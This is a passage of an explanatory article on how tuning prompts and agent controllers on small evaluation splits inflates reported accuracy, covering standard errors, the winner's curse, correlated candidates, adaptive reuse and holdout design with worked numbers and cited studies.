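# Inflated accuracy from tuning prompts and agent controllers on small evaluation splits

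## What a reported accuracy is meant to measure

A language-model pipeline is a fixed language model together with the prompts, tools and control logic around it. Developers can improve such a pipeline a good deal without training the model. They run it on a small set of test tasks, read the failures, change a prompt or a rule, and run it again. When the score stops rising, they report it. If the reported score includes the tasks that guided the changes, it tends to be higher than the same pipeline would get on new tasks of the same kind. Statisticians call this excess an optimistic bias. It arises even when developers never copy an answer into a prompt.

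Machine-learning researchers have long known this problem from tuning the settings of learning algorithms. With language models, far more of the system lies outside the trained model, and people often tune that part on a few dozen tasks.

### What developers tune

The controller is the code and rules that decide which step an agent takes next, which tool it uses, and when it retries or stops. Many papers call it a harness or a scaffold, and some include the prompts in it. It can make up most of an agent's software. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) cites an audit of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that classified about 98.4% of its code as harness and 1.6% as AI decision logic.

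Without touching the model's weights, a developer can change at least the following:

- the instructions in the prompt, for instance a checklist of company policy for a customer-service agent;
- the worked examples that the prompt shows the model before the real task;
- the descriptions of tools. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, and they cured it by rewriting the description of the search tool, as Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) recounts;
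- routing rules, which send a task to one prompt template or tool rather than another;
- retry limits, and what happens after a malformed tool call. Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, let an automatic optimiser add code that silently corrects a bad argument, or blocks the call and returns an error so that the model tries again;
- stopping rules, such as a cap on turns or a self-check before the agent submits its answer.

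These pieces depend on one another. A new verification step may need extra stored state and a different stopping rule, so *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole programs rather than single settings.

Because all of this affects the outcome, a reported accuracy measures the whole pipeline, not the model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) explains that evaluating an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) means evaluating the harness and the model together. The choice of harness, or scaffold, can have a large effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models on the same tasks under different scaffolds. Agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.85 on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard to 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.58).

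### Pilot splits and holdouts

A candidate is any version of the prompt or controller that a developer scores during tuning. The developer divides the evaluation tasks into disjoint sets called splits. A pilot split is one whose scores or failures led to any change in the pipeline. A holdout is a split that influenced no choice about the pipeline before the developer scored it. For example, a developer with 100 tasks might divide them into four splits of 25, tune the pipeline on the first three, and keep the fourth as a holdout.

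A split can influence the choice of system even if no one reads its individual failures. Zhao and colleagues propose and test edits on a repair split, accept candidates on a gate split, and use a scorecard split only once, at the end. The repair and gate splits are both pilot splits in the sense used here, because a pass rate on the gate is enough to steer the choice. In *MLExpert* (2026), one model tuned the scaffold around a second, fixed model on all 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Those problems are also a pilot split, even though the tuning model received only aggregate accuracy, call counts and sanitised error summaries. Three other years of the competition, with 30 problems each, gave no feedback and served as holdouts.

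A held-out split can also stop being held out at the final selection step. In its memory experiments, *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) took the three candidates with the highest training scores, ran them on the held-out tasks, and reported the best result. The paper acknowledges that this selects partly on the held-out split. On one benchmark, its method's three candidates scored between 59.25% and 60.75%, so the choice could not have changed the reported figure by much, but that figure still came from a split used for selection. The textbook rule is to use the test set only once (Raschka, 2018, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*).

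Raschka also gives the general definition of statistical bias: the expected value of an estimate minus the true value of the thing it estimates. For a pipeline that becomes

$$\text{optimistic bias} = \mathbb{E}[\text{reported score}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score of the same pipeline on fresh tasks}].$$

The expectation is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole procedure, each with newly drawn tasks. A single reported accuracy can therefore be too low by chance, even if the method that produced it tends to overestimate accuracy.

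### How far 25 tasks can be off

The 25 tasks in a split matter mainly as a sample of the similar tasks that the pipeline will meet later. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an overview from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on exactly the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the broader universe of similar questions. A tuned score is tempting because a pipeline that solves 20 of its 25 pilot tasks does have a benchmark accuracy of 80%, give or take some luck between runs, but that figure is misleading as an estimate of its generalized accuracy.

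Leave tuning aside for a moment and consider a pipeline that was fixed before anyone ran it on these tasks. Let $p$ be its accuracy on fresh tasks. Each task yields a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$. The average over $n$ unrelated tasks has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed accuracy and $p$:

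$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.70$, the standard error is 9.2 percentage points for 25 tasks and 5.3 points for 75, so tripling the number of tasks reduces it by a factor of only about 1.7. With 25 tasks, roughly one score in twenty will differ from the true accuracy by 18 points or more.

The formula holds up reasonably well. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 40 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and measured how much a submitted system's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 7.1 points; the formula gives 7.2 for 40 tasks at $p = 0.70$. But the tasks have to be unrelated. Qiu also drew sets of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the set had ten variants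 from each of 10 templates, which is about what the formula gives for 25 tasks.

On sets this small, even the usual error bar is slightly too short. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score and should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. In simulations reported in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), it did so 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. It fails completely when a pipeline solves all of its tasks or none of them, because the standard error is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian one. For a pipeline that solves 25 of 25 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 100%.

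Running the same tasks again removes only part of the noise in a reported accuracy. The model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces that noise. It does not reduce the noise from which tasks happen to be in the set. In Miller's worked example, with task difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, at least a third of the variance remains however many times the evaluator repeats the run. Readers can easily miss this in published tables. Hong and colleagues report 75.40 ± 1.19% on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where 1.19 is the standard deviation over five runs on those same tasks. As an estimate of accuracy on similar tasks, 75.40% could have a standard error of as much as 3 points.

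Small differences between candidates deserve the same suspicion. Sengupta and Wang describe four rounds of hand-tuning on 89 tasks. Only one round beat the version with all the new features off, by 17 solved tasks to 15, which they call a clean win. The gap is 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of a score of 17 out of 89 is 4.2 points. Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. But even if the new version solved every task the old one did and two more, chance alone would favor the new version on both of those tasks one time in four.

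People work with so few tasks because agent runs are expensive and good tasks are hard to write. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations calls 20 to 50 simple tasks "a great start" because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. That seems right for noticing improvements, since an edit that takes a pipeline from 30% to 70% will stand out from a 9-point error. But the argument does not carry over to measuring the accuracy in the final report.

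### A frozen pipeline or a tuning procedure

Even with unlimited fresh tasks, a report could give two different accuracies. One is the accuracy of the frozen pipeline, the particular set of prompts and rules that tuning produced. The tuning procedure also has an accuracy, which is the average fresh-task accuracy of the pipelines it would produce if someone reran it from the start on newly drawn tuning tasks.

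Suppose a tuner chooses between two prompts, A and B, which solve 74% and 66% of fresh tasks. With 25 tuning tasks, noise leads the tuner to pick B about one time in four. A developer who ran the tuner once and got A has a pipeline that is 74% accurate. Another team, planning to run the same tuner on 25 tasks of its own, should expect an accuracy of 0.75 × 74 + 0.25 × 66 = 72%. Both figures are unbiased, the first for the chosen prompt and the second for the tuning procedure.

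Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, who also propose a correction method called SIREN, write the second quantity down formally. Let $D$ be the tuning tasks, $\hat a(D)$ the pipeline that the tuner returns, and $\mu(a)$ the fresh-task accuracy of a pipeline $a$. The target is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(\hat a(D))\right],$$

where the average runs over new draws of $D$ and over the tuner's own randomness. The accuracy of the frozen pipeline is $\mu(\hat a(D))$ for the one $D$ that the developer actually had.

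Statisticians have argued over the same distinction for ordinary prediction models. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, note that a practitioner about to deploy a fitted model cares most about that model's error, while a researcher comparing fitting methods may be interested in the average error over training sets. Cross-validation fits a model several times on part of the data and tests each fit on the rest. They proved that, for linear regression, it estimates the average error more accurately than the error of the particular fitted model. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) similarly describes cross-validation as evaluating a modelling strategy.

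A holdout score is an unbiased estimate of the frozen pipeline's accuracy, and over many repetitions of the whole exercise it would also average out to $\theta$. But nobody can tell from one run how much the next run of the tuner would differ, and it may differ a lot. Zhao and colleagues ran each of their optimisers up to 16 times per benchmark. One optimiser, a simple hill-climber that edits only the prompt, improved a simulated retail agent by 4.7 points on average. Its best run gained 23.0 points, while its runs on the least favourable of the four task splits lost 13.5 points on average. Each run was scored on 74 tasks kept out of the search, so some of the spread is sampling noise. Still, a developer who had run the optimiser once and published a gain of 23 points would have described that pipeline fairly but given readers a very misleading idea of what to expect from the optimiser.

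### Problems that resemble the bias

Scores are also inflated by contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers are in the model's training data. This happens before tuning begins, and a holdout does not protect against it because the model may have memorised the holdout tasks too. Avoiding contamination requires tasks that the model cannot have seen. Partly for this reason, NIST opened an evaluation programme in July 2026 on datasets that model developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026). Bias from tuning can appear even on newly written tasks.

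The tasks may also differ from those met in use. Optimistic bias is defined using fresh tasks from the same source as the tuning tasks, but users' tasks may come from elsewhere. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised controller that picked its prompt template by the number and average length of the labels in the examples it received. One template allowed several labels at once, which suits LawBench, a legal benchmark where a case can involve several charges. The controller's rule chose the same template for Banking77, where each customer query has exactly one correct label. For a customer in the United States who needed a new card, the pipeline returned two labels and got the answer wrong. Testing on fresh LawBench tasks would not have exposed this fault.

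Ordinary sampling error is the easiest thing to confuse with optimistic bias, because both are worst on small splits. For a pipeline fixed in advance, sampling error makes some scores too high and others too low, and these errors cancel over many repetitions, while an optimistic bias remains. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 on the development set, then differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples. The paper presents this as overfitting that the small set had hidden. That may be right, but the tie alone is weak evidence for it. Each 24-task score has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so two untuned prompts whose true accuracies were 8 points apart would tie or rank in the wrong order in more than a quarter of such comparisons.

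## Why the best-scoring prompt looks better than it is

Sampling errors average out over many repetitions only if the developer doesn't use the scores to choose which one to report. Suppose two prompts are equally good, and chance independently moves each score 5 points up or 5 points down with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is 5 points too high unless both prompts are unlucky, which happens one time in four and makes it 5 points too low. A developer who reports the higher score therefore overstates that prompt's accuracy by an average of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points.

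This excess is selection luck, the part of the chosen candidate's score that comes from chance on the tasks used to choose it. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse. It appears even when no candidate is better than any other. Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, simulated 100 coin-flip labels with unrelated features and used cross-validation to pick the best setting of a classifier. Every setting had a true error rate of 50%, but the winning setting's measured error rate averaged 45.6% with 10 features and 44.5% with 2,000.

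### How large the luck is

Give each candidate $k$ a true accuracy $\mu_k$ on fresh tasks, and write its score as

$$X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_k] = 0,$$

so that no score is biased on its own. Let $\hat k$ be the highest scorer and $k^*$ the candidate that is truly best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\hat k}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X_{k^*}] = \mu_{k^*} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{\hat k}].$$

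The left-hand inequality holds because the top score is at least as high as the score of $k^*$, and the right-hand one because no candidate is truly better than $k^*$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[\mu_{\hat k}]$ from both ends gives $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\hat k}] \ge 0$. The bias is strictly positive if another candidate has any chance of outscoring the truly best one. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves the same result from Jensen's inequality. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or whether the candidates' errors are related.

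Putting a number on the bias does take such assumptions. Suppose that $K$ candidates have the same true accuracy and that their errors are independent and roughly normal, each with standard error SE. Then

$$\text{bias} \approx \mathrm{SE} \times \kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)],$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal variables. All $K$ of them lie below a value $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. That determines how the largest one behaves, and numerical integration gives its mean. For $K = 10$ the mean is 1.54.

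Suppose ten equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, are scored on 75 tasks. The standard error of each score is 5.3 points, and the highest score is on average 5.3 × 1.54 ≈ 8 points too high. The developer would report about 78% for a prompt no better than the other nine. With 25 tasks, the highest score would be on average 14 points too high.

| Prompts tried | $\kappa_K$ | Bias, independent errors (points) | Bias, errors correlated at 0.8 (points) |
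|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13.3 | 5.9 |

All rows are for prompts with a true accuracy of 70%, scored on 75 tasks. Going from one prompt to ten inflates the best score by 8 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 5 more.

The normal approximation is good in this example but can fail badly near the top of the scale, where a prompt with a true accuracy of 97% can score at most 3 points too high. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, stored the results of language-model configurations and small classifiers on large test sets, then drew small sets from those results thousands of times. In three groups of eight classifiers that were all above 95% accurate,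 with eight items per classifier, the normal approximation predicted a bias of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual bias was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

### Prompts that fail the same tasks

Independence is usually the wrong assumption for prompts. The developer scores them all on the same tasks, and a hard task defeats most of them. If the pilot split happens to contain many easy tasks, all ten scores rise together, which has no influence on which prompt wins. A simple model separates this common error from each candidate's own:

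$$X_k = \mu_k + \mathrm{SE}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k\right).$$

$Z_0$ is the same for every candidate, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two candidates' errors. Because $Z_0$ plays no part in the choice, it still averages zero for the winner. Only the $Z_k$ term produces selection luck, so for equally good candidates

$$\text{bias} \approx \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times \kappa_K.$$

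At $\rho = 0.8$ the extra factor is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, which reduces the bias for ten prompts on 75 tasks from 8 points to 3.6.

Whether a correlation of 0.8 is realistic depends on how often the prompts disagree. If two prompts have the same accuracy $p$, and exactly one of them succeeds on a fraction $d$ of tasks, then their correlation $\rho$ satisfies $1-\rho = d/(2p(1-p))$. At 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means they disagree on 8.4% of tasks, or about 6 out of 75. Substituting this into the bias formula cancels $p$ and leaves $\kappa_K\sqrt{d/(2n)}$, which a developer can compute from the logs. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and a rewrite changed the outcome on very roughly 3 to 20% of tasks. For ten equally good prompts on 75 tasks, disagreement in that range gives a bias of 2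 to 6 points.

The correlation must also be calculated for the score that decides the winner. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five fine-tuned versions of one small model on two benchmarks. The typical correlation was about 0.9 for accuracy over all questions pooled, but 0.46 for the unweighted average of the two benchmark accuracies. The average had a lower correlation because the smaller benchmark supplied 91% of its sampling variance, despite having under a tenth of the questions. The same could happen when a developer averages accuracy over task categories of very unequal size.

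Comparing prompts on the same tasks cancels the errors they share, so giving each prompt its own tasks is a bad idea. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the top score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered 8 questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. Smaller sets alone would multiply the noise by $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, but the excess grew sixfold, so much of the remaining increase must come from the lost cancellation.

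In the shared design, Viakhirev and colleagues also found that the winner's true accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best configuration. The winner's score therefore overstated its true accuracy by about 3.5 points, but the selection had worked well, and a developer would have been right to deploy the winner.

### When one prompt is truly better

Ties are the worst case. For two candidates the normal model gives an exact answer. Let $\delta$ be the true gap between them, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, and $\varphi$ the normal density. Then

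$$\text{bias} = \tau\,\varphi(\delta/\tau).$$

With independent errors and 25 tasks, the winner of the earlier two prompts, which solve 74% and 66% of fresh tasks, scores 4.2 points too high on average. The bias would be 5.2 points if both prompts solved 70%. With 75 tasks, these biases fall to 1.7 and 3.0 points. When one prompt is better, adding tasks reduces the noise and also makes that prompt win more often, so the bias falls faster than the standard error.

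For larger groups, Hu and Tang derive a formula in which the candidates' true accuracies are themselves spread out, with standard deviation $s$. Writing $e = \mathrm{SE}\sqrt{1-\rho}$ for the noise that belongs to each candidate alone,

$$\text{bias} = \kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

When $s = 0$, this gives the earlier result. In the example with correlated errors, $e$ is 2.4 points. If the ten prompts' true accuracies have a spread of $s = 5$ points, the bias drops from 3.6 to 1.6 points.

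The same model predicts that a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's lead over the group average is real. Hu and Tang tested this in nine settings. They picked the best of each batch of rewrites on 8 to 256 items, then measured its lead again on the rest of a 600-item set. The predicted fraction was off by 0.064 on average. When the best was picked on 16 items, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead remained on the other items, so in some settings the lead was nearly all luck.

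If one option is far ahead, it may be best to leave its score uncorrected. In the simulated experiments of *Valuing Winners* (2026), the uncorrected score often had the lowest overall error in such cases, because any correction adds noise. In prompt tuning, such clear leads probably occur mostly at the start. Once the prompt's obvious faults are fixed, further edits tend to make small differences, and near-ties become common.

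### Lucky tasks and lucky runs

Both the draw of tasks and the model's variation between runs can make a prompt score too well. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a pipeline solves task $i$ on a single run. If the developer runs each of $n$ tasks $R$ times and averages, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{R}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the task noise and $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$ is the run noise. Wang (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. For a single run, the two add up to the familiar $p(1-p)$.

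A pipeline that always solves half of the tasks, never solves a tenth of them, and solves each of the other 40% half the time would have an accuracy of 70%, with a task variance of 0.11 and a run variance of 0.10. On 75 tasks, its standard error would be 5.3 points with one run per task, 4.0 with ten, and 3.8 with infinitely many.

Repeated runs reduce selection luck by much more than that. Each candidate has its own run noise, which can make it win by luck, but the candidates share much of their task noise, and shared noise doesn't affect which one wins. Suppose a developer tries ten wordings that don't change the chance of solving any task. The winner's score is 5.6 points too high with one run per prompt and 1.8 points too high with ten. Running the winner once more on the same tasks and reporting only the new score would remove this bias entirely.

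In this example the scores of two such prompts correlate at only 0.52, because run noise makes up nearly half of the variance. A correlation of 0.8 is possible only if a pipeline's results seldom change between runs, and many agents are less consistent than that. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups of coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 task attempts. The tasks never changed, so all the variation came from the runs. Each set-up's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

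Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token, did not help. Rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences that grow. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then differed in whether the next word was "search" or "check" in a step about the source code. One run ended up fixing the bug, while the other broke the file.

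These repeated runs also show selection luck, since the candidates were identical. Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds averaged 23.9% over ten runs at the usual temperature, and its best run scored 26.4%. Someone who mistook the ten runs for ten different prompts would have credited the best one with a 2.5-point improvement. The formula predicts 2.2 points from the measured standard deviation of 1.4. The gap is much larger on small splits. The median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.9 points on 75 similar tasks, where the best of ten identical runs would score about 6 points too high.

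Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent. That figure applies only to those 500 tasks, and an edit may help the tasks in a set more than it helps fresh ones. Suppose a new rule in the prompt fixes refunds in foreign currencies, which make up 2% of all customer requests but 4 of the 75 pilot tasks. The rule adds 5.3 points on every run of the pilot split, but 2 points on fresh tasks.

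Repeated runs therefore help more when run noise is larger than task noise. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, run noise was usually larger, and averaging over runs made much smaller differences detectable. But on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, task noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8. If a language model grades the answers, inconsistency in its grades adds to the run noise, and averaging several grades for each answer reduces it. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

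### A hundred prompts that act like three

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (August 2026) directly measured this bias for prompts. The study used three text-classification tasks (SST-2, Subj and AG News) and two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It recorded whether each candidate prompt produced the right answer on each item, then varied the number of candidates, $N$, from 1 to 100 and the number of development items, $m$, from 20 to 200. The bias grew with $N$ and shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, as the theory predicts. It reached 8.8 percentage points on Subj with 100 candidates and 100 items.

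The study also estimated the effective number of candidates, meaning the number of independent draws that would behave like the correlated pool. For pools of 105 to 111 prompts, this number was about 1.5 to 3.5 by two estimates.

A bias of 8.8 points is hard to reconcile with 3.5 independent draws. On 100 items, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points. The expected maximum of 3.5 independent draws is about 0.94 standard errors above the mean, so the bias would be at most 4.7 points. A bias of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors, which would require about 16 independent draws.

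Most likely, "effective number" means something different in each calculation. One estimate is a participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions account for most of the variation among candidates. By the usual formula, $K$ candidates with equal correlations $\rho$ have a ratio of $K/(1+(K-1)\rho^2)$. As $K$ grows, this ratio levels off at $1/\rho^2$, but selection luck keeps growing because each new candidate adds its own $Z_k$. A hundred candidates correlated at 0.53 have a participation ratio of 3.5 and a bias of up to 8.6 points, which is close to the measured value.

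The other estimate works backwards from the observed selection gap, so it ought to reproduce the bias. It may use a common approximation for the expected maximum, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, which is far too large when $K$ is small. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the right value is 1.03. Under that approximation, a gap of 1.76 standard errors corresponds to about 5 draws instead of 16. This is a guess about the method, and it still leaves a small discrepancy. Yang and Chen base their count on the margin a winner needs to be statistically convincing. In their scenarios, 27 correlated variants need the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. An effective number is therefore of little use without its formula, and the measured bias is safer to rely on.

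Correlation among candidates should make the bias smaller than it would be if they were independent, although the study presents it as making the bias larger. A hundred independent, equally good prompts scored on 100 items could produce a bias of up to 12.5 points, more than the 8.8 measured.

Prompts written by a language model appeared much less diverse than others. Their effective number was 1.7 to 4.1% of their actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Part of this gap may be due to group size. Since an effective number cannot be below 1, a ratio of 1.7% requires at least 59 prompts, which leaves at most about 50 for the other two groups together. If every pair of prompts had a correlation of 0.8, the participation ratio alone would give an effective number that is 15% of the actual number for a group of 10 and 2.6% for a group of 60.

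The study then compared six ways to report the winner:

- its development score as it stands;
- a simple split of the development set;
- the score minus an extreme-value bound for $K$ independent candidates;
- the same bound with the effective number in place of $K$;
- cross-fitting, in which different parts of the data take turns at choosing and scoring (SIREN, from Zhang and colleagues, also keeps these roles apart);
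- a bootstrap estimate, which resamples the data to gauge the bias.

The bound for $K$ independent candidates overcorrected so much that it was worse than no correction. This is unsurprising if the bound uses $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, which would subtract up to 15 points for 100 prompts and 100 items. The bound based on the effective number of candidates had better bias, mean squared error and interval coverage, and it matched or beat all the other methods on mean squared error. However, its accuracy depends on how well a developer can estimate the effective number.

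The formulas so far assume a fixed list of candidates, but real tuners write new prompts in response to earlier scores. In one check, the study resampled its stored results using the numbers of candidates and items from a live run of EvoPromptGA, an evolutionary prompt optimiser. On all three tasks, the bias of the live run fell inside the 90% range that the resampling predicted.

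## What changes when each edit depends on earlier scores

The live run of EvoPromptGA showed about as much bias as a fixed list of prompts would have, but that was one optimiser writing short classification prompts. A developer tuning an agent usually makes more targeted changes, reading what went wrong on particular tasks and writing the next version to fix it. The tasks therefore affect what the candidates contain as well as how they rank.

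### A tuning session, step by step

Tuning by hand tends to go like this:

1. Run the current version on the pilot split and note its score.
2. Read the transcripts of the tasks it failed.
3. Edit the prompt or the controller to fix some of those failures.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks.
5. Keep the edit if the score rose. Otherwise go back to the previous version.

The developer repeats this until the score stops rising or the budget runs out.

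Optimisers automate the same loop. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one model attempts the tasks and a second, often stronger, model reads the attempts and proposes several edits. The optimiser stores every version, transcript and score for use in later rounds. At the end, it returns the version that scored highest on the tuning tasks. The optimiser agents in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) also track which prompt descended from which, and sometimes drop a line of edits and restart from an ancestor that had done well.

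Because of step 5, the developer always holds the highest-scoring version so far, so after $K$ versions the session ends with the highest of $K$ scores. If the developer had written all $K$ versions before seeing any result, this would be exactly best-of-$K$ selection, and the expected maximum would give its bias. Writing them one after another usually makes the bias larger, because each new version inherits some of the luck in the score of the version it was edited from.

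Suppose a developer tests ten edits that don't change accuracy on fresh tasks, because each fixes as many tasks as it breaks. On a pilot split of 75 tasks, each edit changes the result on a different four, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a break. If the developer tries each edit separately on the original prompt and reports the best result, the score rises by 3.9 points on average. If the developer instead applies the edits in sequence and keeps those that raise the score, each of the ten adds an average of 0.75 correct tasks, or 1 point, so the score rises by an average of 10 points through luck alone.

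The 10 points are towards the high end for edits of this size, because real edits overlap and a later one may undo what an earlier one gained by luck. A child inherits only its parent's luck with the tasks. When an agent's results vary between runs, the child gets new run noise but still has to beat its parent's lucky score, and some good edits will fail to do so.

### What adaptive reuse adds

Adaptive reuse means scoring new candidates on tasks whose earlier scores shaped those candidates. It leads to inherited luck, and it also inflates the score of an edit aimed at a particular failure, even if the developer never compares that edit with a rival. A developer who reads failures looks for rare cases like the foreign-currency refunds. A single such case is 1.3% of a 75-task split. If such cases make up 0.2% of real requests, a rule that handles them gains at least 1.3 points on the pilot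 split but only 0.2 on fresh tasks.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares agent optimisers, including one sold by the company its authors work for. Another, GEPA, has a language model read records of failed attempts and rewrite the prompt. On hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, with the new text organised as named lessons from individual tasks. The agent's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When new tasks were added to the set, the tuned agent passed 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the untuned agent.

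The drop below the untuned agent may be only one run out of 44, since the percentages are consistent with 12 tasks at first and 22 after the expansion, each run twice. The text of the prompt is stronger evidence than the drop. A third optimiser in the comparison, Meta Harness, made only a general repair to how the agent detects finished commands and handles malformed tool calls in the first round. Its agent passed 68.2% of the expanded set.

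To look for this kind of fitting systematically, Ding and colleagues had an analysis agent find mechanisms that exploited quirks of the benchmark. They checked its findings by hand, switched those mechanisms off and scored the pipeline again. In 21 settings where tuning had produced a statistically significant gain, the mechanisms accounted for 54% of it on average. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, one optimiser expanded a 66-line controller for a very small model to 503 lines, including a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. The pipeline then solved every tuning task without calling the model.

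That 54% doesn't measure optimistic bias, because a table of where soap is kept would probably also help on fresh ALFWorld tasks, which come from the same source. On held-out tasks, the tuned version did worse than the original in five of the 21 settings. Two of those five were on SWE-bench Verified, where the audit had found no shortcuts, so the tuned scores there may have been due to luck.

The number of attempts is also hard to know. An optimiser can log every candidate, but a person tuning by hand abandons some versions after five tasks, tries others in a chat window, and rules out ideas because of a failure they remember from last week. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) describes rewording a planning prompt until it solved 8 of 10 tasks, then rewording it to make it do worse until a version solved only 3. The 80% prompt asks the model to narrate a story, while the more conventional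 30% prompt asks for step-by-step planning and gives an example of the output. A reviewer shown both could hardly tell which had been tuned for success, and the post does not report how many wordings were tried in between. Both scores are extremes selected using only 10 tasks, so the true gap is probably much smaller than 50 points.

Even a perfect log would undercount the comparisons, because they include analyses that nobody ran but somebody would have run if the data had come out differently. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes adapting an analysis to its data as an implicit multiple-comparisons problem.

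### Where the usual guarantee fails

Suppose a developer fixes $k$ candidates before seeing any scores, then runs them all on the same $n$ tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one score is far from the truth, and adding up the $k$ chances gives

$$\Pr\left(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon\right) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Keeping the right-hand side at 5% requires $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$. For 75 tasks, $\varepsilon$ is 22 percentage points with 31 candidates and 27 with a thousand. The guarantee is loose, but it weakens slowly as candidates are added because the error grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

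Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show which step breaks when the developer responds to scores. Write the candidate at round $t$ as

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, R_1, \dots, f_{t-1}, R_{t-1}),$$

where $R_i$ is the score of $f_i$ and $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever the developer does with the history. Hoeffding's inequality needs a candidate chosen independently of the tasks. The scores came from the tasks, so $f_t$ depends on them.

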